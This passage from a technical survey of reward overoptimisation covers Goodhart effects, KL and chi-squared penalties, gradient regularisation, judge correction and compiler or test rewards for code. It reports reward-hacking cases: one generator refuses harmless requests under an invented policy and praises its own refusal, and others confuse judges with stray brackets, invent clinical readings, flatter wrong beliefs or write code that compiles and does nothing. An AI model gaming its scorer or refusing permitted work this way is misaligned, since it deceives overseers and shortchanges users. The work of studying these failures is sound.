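Suppose the gold scores have a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.25. The fraction of a proxy score's gain that reflects real quality is then 1/1.25 = 0.8, so an answer whose proxy score is 2 points above average is on average only 1.6 points better, and the other 0.4 points come from noise. If the noise varies as much as the quality does, half of the apparent improvement is noise.

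But the fraction is never negative, so under these assumptions a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score. Regressional Goodhart can make the expected gain smaller than the proxy score suggests, but it cannot turn that gain into a loss. Gao and colleagues' gold scores did fall, so some other effect must have contributed.

One possible cause of the fall in quality is error in the learned score that is occasionally very large. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) distinguish light-tailed errors, whose extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast, from heavy-tailed ones. They prove that optimisation can raise quality indefinitely if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. If the error is heavy-tailed enough, the highest scores come almost entirely from extreme errors, and the average quality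 of the selected answers falls back to its starting level. It can't fall below that level while the error is independent of quality, because a better answer is always more likely to reach any given score.

Quality can therefore end up below the starting level only if the error in the score depends on the answer. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the generator then writes answers far longer than any in that data. They had seen this in other experiments with the same kind of prompts. They call this effect extremal Goodhart and think it caused most of the fall. Kwa and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after finding that the scores two open reward models gave to thousands of texts had mostly light tails. They therefore attribute the fall to a dependence between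 error and quality, but allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails.

In *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues suggest identifying the two causes from the fitted curve, with noise lowering α and extremal Goodhart producing β. The effects probably don't separate so cleanly. A reader raised this doubt in a LessWrong discussion of the paper, and the reply conceded that only some of the noise does.

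Different errors can produce different curves. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the gold score can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, the expected gold score has at most one peak for best-of-n and two related sampling methods. A developer can then find the best n from a single sample of answers with both proxy and gold scores.

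### How many nats a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues left open how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, answer this with a limit on the average gain in gold score:

gain ≤ σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold scores, K is the KL budget in nats, and M is the number of comparisons. The fraction p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and it describes how well comparisons for one prompt carry over to others. Ignoring constants, the attainable gain grows as the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller.

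The proof treats the gold scores of different answers as independent draws from a normal distribution, and it bounds the gain in two ways.

**The KL budget.** A generator that knows nothing about the gold scores has an average gain of zero. Moving K nats away from it can increase the average of any quantity only so much. For any positive number t, a standard inequality gives

t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2

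The second term is the most that a normal distribution with standard deviation σ can contribute. Dividing by t and setting t = √(2K)/σ, which gives the tightest bound, limits the gain to at most σ√(2K). Mroueh had proved a similar limit for any reward whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's.

The number of comparisons limits how much the generator can gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and carry no information about any others, so choosing an answer outside them gains nothing on average. At best, the generator picks the best of the answers that are both relevant to the prompt and included in the comparisons, of which there are about 2pM. The highest of N draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. Here N is 2pM, plus one for the option of gaining nothing, so the limit on the average gain is σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

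Both limits hold at once, so the smaller one applies. They hold however the developer trains the proxy, even when the labels are noisy. Aouad and colleagues also come within a constant factor of the limit by taking about √(2M) answers and comparing every pair.

The data limit grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. If 2pM is 1,000, the gain can be at most 3.7 standard deviations. Ten times as many comparisons raise that limit to 4.3.

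### Testing the limit

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and tested on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers to each. For every proxy, they found the n at which best-of-n had the highest gold score, then checked how this peak depended on M.

With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. For the 4-billion-parameter proxy, the line in √(log M) explained 97.2%. About a third of the noisy labels differed from the noiseless ones, and using them lowered the fits slightly, to between 94.7% and 96.3% for the two smaller proxies.

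Returns to data almost certainly diminish sharply, but the evidence for the square root is weaker. For the smallest proxy, a line in log M fitted almost equally well, at 99.0%, and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better. Log M only doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, from 6.4 to 12.6, so the two curves are hard to tell apart. For the larger proxies with noiseless labels, the square root fitted better by a statistically significant margin. The formula also worked even though the real gold scores weren't normally distributed, which is encouraging.

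None of these experiments used PPO. Besides best-of-n, Aouad and colleagues tried policy tilting, which reweights samples by exp(score/β). Ziegler and colleagues used the same reweighting to estimate the best generator under a KL penalty of weight β. Policy tilting gave nearly the same results as best-of-n, but both methods only choose among answers the reference model has already written. Aouad and colleagues leave policy training to future work.

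### Setting a KL budget

Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget that grows in step with log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one risks optimising the proxy's errors. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so the rule is more useful for adjusting a budget than for choosing one from scratch. If best-of-n peaks at 6 nats with 10,000 comparisons, collecting 100,000 would justify up to log 10, or 2.3, more nats, which means about ten times as many samples per prompt.

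The theorem limits how high quality can peak but doesn't predict that it will fall afterwards. In the idealised model, the proxy is the best estimate that the comparisons allow, and optimising it too far neither raises nor lowers quality. A real proxy can be badly wrong about unfamiliar answers, and when it is, going over the budget lowers quality.

The upper limit also applies to a generator trained with PPO, since the proof covers any method that learns only from the comparisons. But PPO also makes changes that increase the KL distance without affecting the score, so quality may peak at a much larger KL distance than log(pM). A developer using PPO still has to find the peak by having people, or a much better reward model, evaluate the generator at several points during training.

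## Does the KL penalty prevent reward hacking?

The KL penalty is the usual way to keep PPO within a KL budget. Kwa and colleagues describe its main purpose as limiting the damage from errors in the reward model, and there are two reasons to expect it to work. First, Ziegler and colleagues argued that the reward model's scores should be most accurate close to the reference model. Second, if the reference model rarely writes the texts that get undeservedly high scores, a generator can't switch to them without moving far from the reference model and losing reward to the penalty.

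### The cost of an exploit

Suppose some kind of text gets a higher score than it deserves, and the reference model writes such texts with total probability p. A generator that writes nothing else, but keeps the proportions among them, gives each one 1/p times its reference probability. The log ratio is then the same for every text it writes, so

KL = log(1/p)

If a generator always uses an exploit that the reference model produces once in a thousand texts, the KL divergence rises by log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. At β = 0.05, this reduces the reward by 0.35. If the exploit raises the score by more than 0.35, the generator still gets more reward than one that never uses it.

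A generator can also use the exploit only some of the time. In the best generator under the penalty, the exploit's odds are exp(gain/β) times what they were in the reference model. With p = 0.001 and β = 0.05, this gives

| Gain in score from the exploit | Share of the best generator's texts that use it |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 5% |
| 0.35 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 96% |
| 1 | over 99.9% |

The penalty suppresses exploits that gain a little reward but does almost nothing about those that gain a lot. Large gains are realistic, since the scores from Huang and colleagues' smallest reward models span a 14-point range. An exploit's rarity doesn't help much either, because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of that rarity. It is 0.69 for a one-in-a-million exploit and 1.04 for a one-in-a-billion exploit.

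A developer can raise β, but this also limits real improvements. For the penalty to offset the 5-point gain from a one-in-a-thousand exploit, β has to be at least 5/ln(1000), or about 0.72. At that weight, training multiplies the odds of an answer over one that is really 1 point worse by only 4. The KL distance depends on how probable a text was before training, so the penalty is as large for a rare good answer as for a rare bad one.

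The KL penalty works best against gibberish. Kwa and colleagues used a search algorithm to find strings of tokens that got high scores from an open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha. The best string had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama 2-chat. A model that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama 2-chat, and its average score would be only 0.026 higher. At β = 0.05, the penalty would be 0.67, about 26 times the gain.

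The KL penalty is much smaller for fluent exploits. If the reference model ends 5% of its summaries with "What should I do?", a policy that ends every summary that way adds 3 nats of KL divergence, for a penalty of 0.15 points.

### Tests on language models

Gao and colleagues tested the penalty with PPO, using a generator and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. They trained with several values of β and plotted the gold score against KL distance. The penalty made the gold score level off sooner but didn't change it at any given distance, so the effect was like stopping an unpenalised run early. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between the two scores.

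A KL penalty that works like early stopping is still useful, because the generator can settle at some distance from the reference model instead of drifting further. But choosing β well requires the gold score, just as choosing when to stop does. If β is too low, the penalty may not stop the drift in time, as happened when Fu and Xue used PPO with an ordinary reward model. At their β of 0.01, the penalty is only 0.07 for an exploit that has a one-in-a-thousand probability under the reference model.

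Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. They also noticed that clipping, which indirectly slows the drift from the reference model, seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, but they couldn't explain why.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a similar result with GRPO. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models as judges, training them to predict the marks, from 0 to 9, that the larger gpt-oss-120b gave to about 164,000 answers. The larger model also provided the gold score. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B against a 14-billion-parameter judge, with the KL coefficient β set to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Llama hacked the judge in much the same way at every setting.

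All of these penalties were weak for a score that runs from 0 to 9. At β = 0.1, an exploit that gains 3 points is worth using unless the reference model writes it less than once in about ten trillion (e³⁰) texts. GRPO also divides the scores by their standard deviation, which weakens the penalty further when the answers to a prompt score within a point of each other. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary values of β don't protect against a flawed judge, but it doesn't show what a much larger β would do.

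Liu and colleagues also found that a generator can fool the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b. They trained some judges to reason in writing before giving a mark, using gpt-oss-120b's reasoning as examples. Generators trained against these judges got high marks from gpt-oss-120b too. But the Llama generator had learned to refuse harmless requests, cite an invented policy that forbade them, and add a note praising its refusal. It scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A rising gold score therefore isn't proof of quality when it comes from another language model. These runs had no KL penalty, so they don't show whether one would have helped.

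The best evidence for the penalty comes from Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with Dr. GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In some runs, a program checked the answer and its format. In others, a 1.5-billion-parameter judge model was given the correct answer and graded the response from 1 to 5. The table shows accuracy on test problems, including results for their own method, gradient regularisation.

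| Training | Program, 0.5B model | Program, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a KL penalty, generators learned to confuse the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, and the larger model ended up far worse than it began. The penalty prevented most of this for the larger model but helped the smaller one only slightly. Early stopping might have worked as well, because accuracy in a run without the penalty peaked early and then fell.

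A second experiment separates the two effects better. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to follow general instructions with a reward model, then used GPT-4.1-Nano to compare the results with reference answers. They stopped every run early and searched for the best β. The penalty still raised the win rate from 12.8% to 16.9% for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, from 21.7% to 27.6% for the 1.5-billion one, and from 44.2% to 52.8% for the 3-billion one. If the penalty were only a form of early stopping, it should have added little here. The disagreement with Gao and colleagues may come from the optimiser, which differed from their PPO, or from the search for β.

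### Scores with extreme errors

Kwa and colleagues asked whether a KL penalty can protect against heavy-tailed errors, which are occasionally enormous. Their first theorem is that if the reference model's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target score and any KL distance above zero, some generator stays within that distance of the reference model and has an average score above the target.

The proof constructs such a generator. With probability 5/t it writes a text that scores above t, and otherwise it behaves like the reference model. This raises the average score by about 5, and the high-scoring texts become rarer as t grows. The table compares a reference model whose scores exceed t with probability 1/t³ (a heavy-tailed power law) to one whose scores exceed t with probability e⁻ᵗ (light-tailed).

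| Threshold t | Share of texts above t | KL distance, power law | KL distance, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 0.49 nats | 4.8 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.07 nats | 5.0 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005% | 0.0001 nats | 5.0 nats |

With the power law, the KL distance shrinks towards zero, so no value of β makes the penalty outweigh the gain from the exploit. If real quality is light-tailed, its average can hardly change over such a small distance, by a second theorem. The generator then has a huge score but is no better than the reference model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

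If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality is light-tailed with no upper limit, the best generator's average quality rises without limit as β falls towards zero. The developer can then safely weaken the penalty.

Neither result describes a typical PPO run well. Under the heavy-tail theorem, a bad generator exists, but PPO has to sample an exploit before learning it, and in practice it will never sample a text with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. A score with a fixed range, such as a checker's 0 or 1, can't have heavy tails.

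The favourable result assumes that a reward model's errors are independent of the answers' true quality, which is probably false of real reward models. The result can fail even if the errors average zero at every level of quality. In one such example from Kwa and colleagues, only middling answers have any error, so selecting for very high scores mostly finds middling answers with errors that raise their scores. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on imperfect reward models has worked as well as it has.

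### Replacing KL with another divergence

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue for penalising a different quantity, the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = Σ π(y)²/ρ(y) − 1

If a policy always uses an exploit that has probability p under the reference model, then χ² = 1/p − 1. The square root of χ², which is used below, is about 32 for a one-in-a-thousand exploit and 1,000 for a one-in-a-million exploit. The KL distance only doubles between the two, from 6.9 to 13.8 nats.

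They define a proxy as a score that correlates with the true score over the reference model's outputs, and reward hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leaves the true score lower than the reference model's. This definition is stricter than overoptimisation, because the true score can fall a long way from its peak and still be above the reference model's.

Let r be the correlation, and rescale both scores so that they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the reference model's texts. Then

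proxy = r × true score + √(1 − r²) × error

where the error also has a standard deviation of 1 and is uncorrelated with the true score. Moving away from the reference model can raise the average error, but by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it can't raise it by more than √χ². Therefore

gain in true score ≥ [ gain in proxy − √(1 − r²) × √χ² ] / r

A generator that maximises the bracketed expression has a guaranteed minimum true score. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the same weight for the penalty, √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation, so a better proxy needs a weaker penalty. The bound requires only that the error have finite variance, not that it be independent of quality or light-tailed. In the power-law example above, χ² is about 25t, so it grows as the exploit becomes more extreme, while the KL distance vanishes.

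The guarantee is very conservative. Suppose r is 0.8, the proxy scores follow a normal distribution, and the generator writes only the top-scoring fraction of the reference model's texts. The guaranteed gain is largest when that fraction is about 30%, which puts the generator only 1.2 nats from the reference model. Real errors are rarely as bad as the bound assumes, so a generator could usually move further from it.

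Laidlaw and colleagues tested a chi-squared penalty with their algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization, on simulations of traffic, a pandemic, and blood-glucose control, and on a language model trained on human feedback. The penalty was usually less sensitive to its weight than a KL penalty and often gave a higher true score. Part of the improvement came from comparing the situations two policies reach, whereas the usual penalty compares only the policies' choices in each situation. This matters less for text, because the token-level KL penalties already add up to a measure of how much the policies differ over whole texts.

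Chi-squared is also harder to estimate, because it is the average of π/ρ over the generator's texts, minus one, and a few texts with very large ratios can dominate that average. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an extra network to approximate the divergence. Setting the weight from the formula also requires an estimate of r, which requires true scores for some of the reference model's texts.

### When the penalty preserves errors

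The best generator under the KL penalty keeps the reference model's mix of passing answers. For each prompt, wrong answers that the checker accepts therefore make up the same share of accepted answers as they did under the reference model, whatever the value of β. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) asked in *Wrong the Same Way* whether training without a penalty would lower that share.

One experiment used a transformer with 101,706 parameters, which answered 64 single-digit multiplication problems with two-digit strings. There were 100 possible answers, so every probability and the policy gradient could be calculated exactly, without sampling. For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. At the start, the accepted wrong answer had 12.8% of the probability the model gave to the two accepted answers, averaged over problems.

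When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, training cut that share to 2.5%. When all 64 problems shared the same one, it ended at 16%, with large differences between runs. This happens because all the problems use the same weights. If a wrong answer is accepted on only one problem, each rejection on the other 63 lowers its probability everywhere. If every problem accepts it, there are no rejections to lower its probability. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems that shared a wrong answer no longer mattered.

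A KL penalty removed the benefit in the first case. Raising β to 0.3 left the share of wrong answers where it had started and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. Accuracy probably fell partly because, at β = 0.3, even the best generator multiplies the odds of acceptance by only 28, so a problem that the starting model passed 5% of the time reaches only 60%. The experiment is far smaller than any practical language model and didn't use PPO, but it shows that staying close to the reference model also means keeping its mistakes.

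Repairing the checker can help more if it targets the right errors. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that each stopped the checker from accepting the same number of wrong answers. Accuracy reached 98.7% when the repair removed the wrong answer shared by all problems, and 90.9% when it removed wrong answers scattered across problems. At a higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 percentage points.

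### Avoiding sharp peaks in the score

Gradient regularisation, the method in the last row of the GSM8K table, doesn't measure distance from a reference model. Ackermann and colleagues subtract a multiple of the squared length of the gradient from the average score J:

J − γ ‖∇J‖²

This steers training towards weights where small changes have little effect on the score. The idea is that exploits tend to be sharp peaks in the score. If adding a few brackets to an answer raises its score a lot but barely changes its quality, the score must be wrong for at least one of the two versions.

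To apply it, the training program computes the gradient, moves the weights slightly along it, and computes the gradient again on the same texts. The difference between the two gradients shows how the gradient's length is changing. In one set of experiments, this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the texts took 7.4 seconds, so the extra time was comparatively small.

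Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty in all four columns of the table and at all three model sizes in the instruction-following experiment, with win rates of 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2%. The theory behind it is less solid than these results, because the proof assumes continuous actions instead of tokens. The method could also fail on an exploit that isn't sharp, which could be a general habit such as making every answer longer. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that it might make hacking worse in that case.

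Ackermann and colleagues also tried keeping the KL penalty but periodically replacing the reference model with the current generator. On Reddit summaries, these resets did better than any fixed β. They raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model from 62.2% to 78.1%. The researchers attribute this to the long training between resets, during which the gradient shrinks and the reward model becomes more accurate on the generator's texts. The formula for the best generator implies that resets only weaken the penalty, because it doesn't account for how training reaches that generator.

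### Correcting the score

A developer can also reduce overoptimisation by retraining the reward model between rounds, as Wolf and colleagues found with PPO, but every round needs new labels and another training run. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) try to get more from a single round by choosing which texts to label.

Rare exploits hardly ever appear in a sample from the starting model. Envelope sampling therefore first optimises a generator against the current judge and then samples from that generator, with extra weight on its less probable texts. Experts label this sample, the developer corrects the judge, and the real training starts from the original model.

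The researchers tested this on writing clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded complete notes, even when they contained invented vital signs such as blood pressure. Only 1.6% of the starting model's notes had three or more invented readings, so a random sample of eight would include such a note 12% of the time. The researchers labelled eight notes, had a language model rewrite the judge's instructions based on them, and trained with Direct Preference Optimization.

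| Notes used to correct the judge | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| From the starting model | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| From envelope sampling | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented the harm, but quality ended only slightly higher than it started. GPT-5.6 Terra rated the notes in place of the experts, so a doctor might rate them differently.

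A second test used questions on which the user states a wrong belief and the judge rewards agreement. The starting model was wrong 3.1% of the time. Dandapanthula and colleagues calculated the best generator at β = 0.25 without running an optimiser, and it was wrong 37.7% of the time. After 256 labels on the starting model's answers, the error was still above 33%. With 256 envelope labels, it fell to 2.1%.

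Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, add penalties during training. A language model periodically reads the generator's outputs, looks for recurring flaws that the reward model seems to encourage, and writes a penalty for each. A judge then applies the penalties to every output. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone eventually lowered results on outside benchmarks, while the penalties allowed longer training and better results. The penalties still helped after the researchers had retrained the reward model on the flaws they had found. However, the method relies on a language model to detect the exploit, and Liu and colleagues' generator got its invented policies past both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1.

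### Why runs with exact checkers drop the penalty

When a program checks the answer, many developers leave out the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues give GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples, and note that the Kimi team kept it in 2025 for stable training. Much of the appeal of leaving it out is that the penalty also discourages rare correct solutions. Always producing a correct solution that the reference model finds once in a million tries means a KL divergence of 13.8 nats, exactly the same as for an equally rare exploit. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 1.38, more than the 1 point the solution earns, and the generator that maximizes reward minus the penalty finds the solution only 2% of the time, compared with the earlier figure of 99.8% at β = 0.05.

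If the checker is right, the penalty slows learning and prevents little reward hacking. In the GSM8K runs with a program, it lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points and barely changed the larger model's.

Dropping the KL penalty removes a source of stability, as Shah and colleagues' runs on old samples showed. Because the checker tests only the answer and perhaps its format, nothing then keeps the rest of the text close to ordinary language.

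Removing the KL penalty loses less protection against a faulty checker than it might seem. An exploit that turns a 0 into a 1 gains a full point, so if the reference model writes that exploit once in a thousand tries, deterring it requires a β of at least 1/ln(1000), or about 0.145. That is about three times the 0.05 that Stiennon and Huang used, and a β that large would deter equally rare correct solutions just as strongly.

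## What happens when a compiler, test suite or solver gives the score?

A symbolic checker reports facts, such as whether a program compiled or printed the right output for a particular input, while a reward model estimates quality. PPO needs a single number, so someone still has to decide what reward each kind of failure gets.

### Turning a verdict into a number

With a score of 1 for success and 0 for everything else, nearly every program for a hard problem scores 0, and PPO learns almost nothing. Shojaee, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a graded scale that is common for code:

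| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| Passes all tests | +1 |
| Runs but fails a test | −0.3 |
| Stops with a runtime error | −0.6 |
| Doesn't compile | −1 |

A generator that can't yet solve a problem can still gain 0.4 for correct syntax and another 0.3 for code that runs to the end. Take one program that runs but fails and another that crashes. With β = 0.05, the ratio of the first program's probability to the second's is e⁶, or about 400, times as high under the best generator with the KL penalty as under the reference model.

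Grading failures helps a generator that never succeeds, but it can teach one that occasionally succeeds to avoid real attempts. Suppose the generator can either print 0, which runs but fails the tests for a score of −0.3, or attempt a real solution, which passes with probability p and crashes otherwise. The attempt scores p − 0.6(1 − p) on average, which is better than −0.3 only if p is above 19%. If failed attempts don't compile, p has to be above 35%. A generator that would solve the problem one time in ten therefore learns to print 0. If passing scored 1 and every failure scored 0, the real attempt would be better at any p above zero.

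GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so it can reinforce a wrong program as strongly as a right one. If seven of eight programs in a group don't compile, the eighth gets an advantage of √7, or about 2.65, whether it passes its tests or runs but fails them. PPO whitens advantages over the whole batch, so it keeps more of the difference between these two cases.

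Jana, Jha and colleagues graded compile errors more finely in *CoTran* (2024). They trained models to translate between Java and Python, alternating PPO with supervised training. A translation that compiled scored 2, and one that failed to compile scored between 0 and 1, with a higher score the later its first error came. To stop the model from earning 2 points with a "Hello, World" program, they multiplied the score by a factor that shrinks as the translation's length departs from that of a correct one. If the correct translation has 100 tokens, a 20-token program that compiles scores 0.01, and a 100-token program with its first error at token 80 scores 0.79.

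### Code that compiles and does nothing useful

CompCoder, the first of the main PPO systems for code, learned from the compiler alone. *Compilable Neural Code Generation with Compiler Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the system, which was built on a version of GPT-2 for code and trained to fill in the last 25 tokens of Python functions. A completion scored +1 if the function compiled and −1 if it didn't, with a KL penalty. Wang and colleagues also trained the generator to predict which of its own completions would compile, and used the predictions to choose among five candidates.

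The full system raised the share of completions that compiled from 46.84% to 94.48%. PPO alone raised it to 76.48%, less than the 81.96% reached by the predictor without PPO. The completions' similarity to the original code barely changed, from 64.47 to 64.53 on a 100-point scale.

If the code before the gap is already valid, a generator can pass the compiler's check by filling the gap with whitespace. Wang and colleagues noticed this, so they set a minimum length and counted blank completions as failures. They also acknowledged that compiling doesn't guarantee correctness. It guarantees especially little in Python, where the compiler accepts a function that uses an undefined variable and the error appears only when that line runs.

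PPOCoder, a system by Shojaee and colleagues, also scores how closely the output resembles a reference program, using two measures. The first is the share of subtrees in the reference's syntax tree, which represents how a program's expressions and statements nest, that also occur in the output's. The second does the same for data flow, meaning which variables get their values from which others. When they trained the 220-million-parameter CodeT5 on the same kind of completion task, the share of outputs that compiled rose from 52.14% to 97.68%, while the share that exactly matched the original code went from 42.61% to 42.63%.

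Solving problems was much harder. On APPS, a collection of programming problems with about 21 tests each, Shojaee and colleagues used the four-level scale above. The share of problems that a 770-million-parameter CodeT5 solved on the first try rose from 1.30% to 1.74%, an increase of about a third from a very low base. On translation from Java to Python, they found that compiler feedback alone helped only a little and the resemblance measures added more.

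Rewarding resemblance to a reference program can give a wrong program a higher score than a correct one. PPOCoder adds the two measures of resemblance, each between 0 and 1, to the score from the compiler and tests. A correct program that takes an unusual approach, with 20% matches on both measures, scores 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4. A near copy of the reference with one wrong operator and 95% matches scores −0.3 + 0.95 + 0.95 = 1.6.

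*Coarse-Tuning Models of Code with Reinforcement Learning Feedback* (Jain, Adiole and colleagues, 2023) replaces the fixed formulas with a learned comparison. Its method, RLCF, trains with PPO on Java programs. A program that doesn't compile gets −1 at the point where the compiler reports the error (the next section covers this kind of localised feedback). If the program compiles, a second network tries to distinguish it from a reference solution, and the program scores higher the better it passes for the reference.

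Neither part worked alone. With only the compiler, the generator wrote nonsense that passed every check. With only the second network, it wrote close imitations of the reference that contained trivial errors. Jain and colleagues also trained an earlier system, CodeRL, which uses a relative of REINFORCE, on the compiler's verdict alone. These are first-try results for a 350-million-parameter model on basic Java problems:

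| Training | Compiles | Passes the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 60.68% | 4.54% |
| CodeRL with the compiler only | 72.39% | 3.62% |
| RLCF | 71.82% | 5.08% |

The fall in the last column is small enough that it could be noise, but nothing suggests that learning to compile helped the model solve problems. With the 770-million-parameter CodeT5, training on compiler feedback alone left the pass rate at about 4.2%, while RLCF raised it to 6.3%. When the model had 100 tries per problem, RLCF raised its pass rate from 9.27% to 16.49%, even though the share of problems with at least one compiling program hardly changed.

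### Showing the generator its test results

A failed test produces an error message or a wrong output as well as a score, and a language model can read these. *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng et al., 2024) used PPO to train Llama 3.1 models to use this feedback. The model gets up to three attempts at a competition problem. After each failure on a set of public tests, the training program adds the results to the conversation and asks for another attempt. A separate set of private tests then determines the score, which is +1 if all of them pass and −1 if any fail. A response without valid code receives a penalty of 0.2.

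The feedback reveals the expected outputs of the public tests, so without the private tests, a generator could copy those outputs into its next program and pass.

The 70-billion-parameter model's success rate on new problems rose from 27.5% to 40.1%, and the 8-billion-parameter model's rose from 10.5% to 16.0%. Much of this improvement came from better use of feedback. When the models instead made three independent attempts, the larger one improved only from 26.2% to 30.3%, and the smaller one fell from 11.8% to 9.7%. The trained models also became much worse at repairing errors when Gehring and colleagues gave them test results from an unrelated problem.

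The gain from training was smaller when the 70-billion-parameter model could make more attempts. With 100 responses and ten submitted programs, its success rate rose from 50.3% to 54.5%. Gehring and colleagues attribute the smaller gain partly to reinforcement learning making the outputs less varied.

*Multi-Programming Language Sandbox for LLMs* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for running the many untrusted programs generated during PPO training. It supports eight programming languages and runs each program in an isolated container with time and memory limits, so a faulty program can't stop the training run.

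### Solvers and instruction counts

Jana and colleagues used a solver to generate better tests. If a Java function has a special case for numbers above 100,000 that are divisible by 7,919, random inputs would rarely reach it. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown, collects the conditions along each path through the program, and uses a solver to find an input that meets them, so that each path gets a test.

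These tests are in Java, so they can't check a Python translation directly. Jana and colleagues had a second model translate the Python back into Java and ran the tests on that. An error in the Python can go undetected if the second model corrects it. For Python-to-Java translation, their complete system raised the share of programs that passed human-written tests by 14.89 percentage points, to 48.68%. Part of that gain came from a new way of splitting code into tokens.

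Some tools return a quantity instead of a verdict. A compiler can apply many optimisations, and their order affects the size of the resulting program. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Compiler-R1*, trained Qwen2.5 models to choose the order, with a score based on how many instructions the compiler saved. They trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with three optimisers and compared the results with the compiler's standard setting for small programs:

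| Optimiser | Average further reduction in instructions |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 3.87% |
| PPO | 3.25% |
| REINFORCE++ | 2.73% |

This is a rare direct comparison of PPO and GRPO, but it provides only limited evidence about which is better. Each run lasted only 40 updates, and PPO beat GRPO on three of the seven test collections. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO reached 8.46%, compared with 6.09% for the best conventional search method. The trained models could call their own search tool, so the result isn't due to the models alone.

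Pan and colleagues' generator can only choose among optimisations that are supposed to preserve what the program does, which limits cheating. The shortest program is an empty one, so a generator that could edit the code freely might learn to delete it.

### What a sound checker guarantees

A checker is sound for a property if everything it accepts has that property. A correct proof checker is sound for "this proof establishes this statement". A test suite that nobody has tampered with is sound for "this program gives these outputs on these inputs", but neither property is quite what the user wants.

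Tests can miss bugs that affect only the inputs they leave out. If a bug affects 10% of inputs, the program passes three random tests 73% of the time and 21 random tests 11% of the time. Jana and colleagues note more generally that testing can show that two programs differ but not that they are equivalent.

A proof covers every input, but someone still has to write the statement being proved, and may write it incorrectly. Suppose a person means to ask about all whole numbers above zero but mistakenly writes a condition that no number can meet. The statement is then trivially true, and a one-line proof is valid. A generator trained on such problems gets the full score for proofs that don't establish the intended result.

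*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues that every checker is only a proxy for what people intend, and cites Rice's theorem in support. The theorem rules out any procedure that can decide, for every program, whether it has some non-trivial property of behaviour. But it doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program meets a particular specification, and a developer could require the generator to supply the proof. The paper's stronger argument is that people often can't say exactly what they want until they see an example that gets it wrong.

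### Right answers with hardly any Prolog

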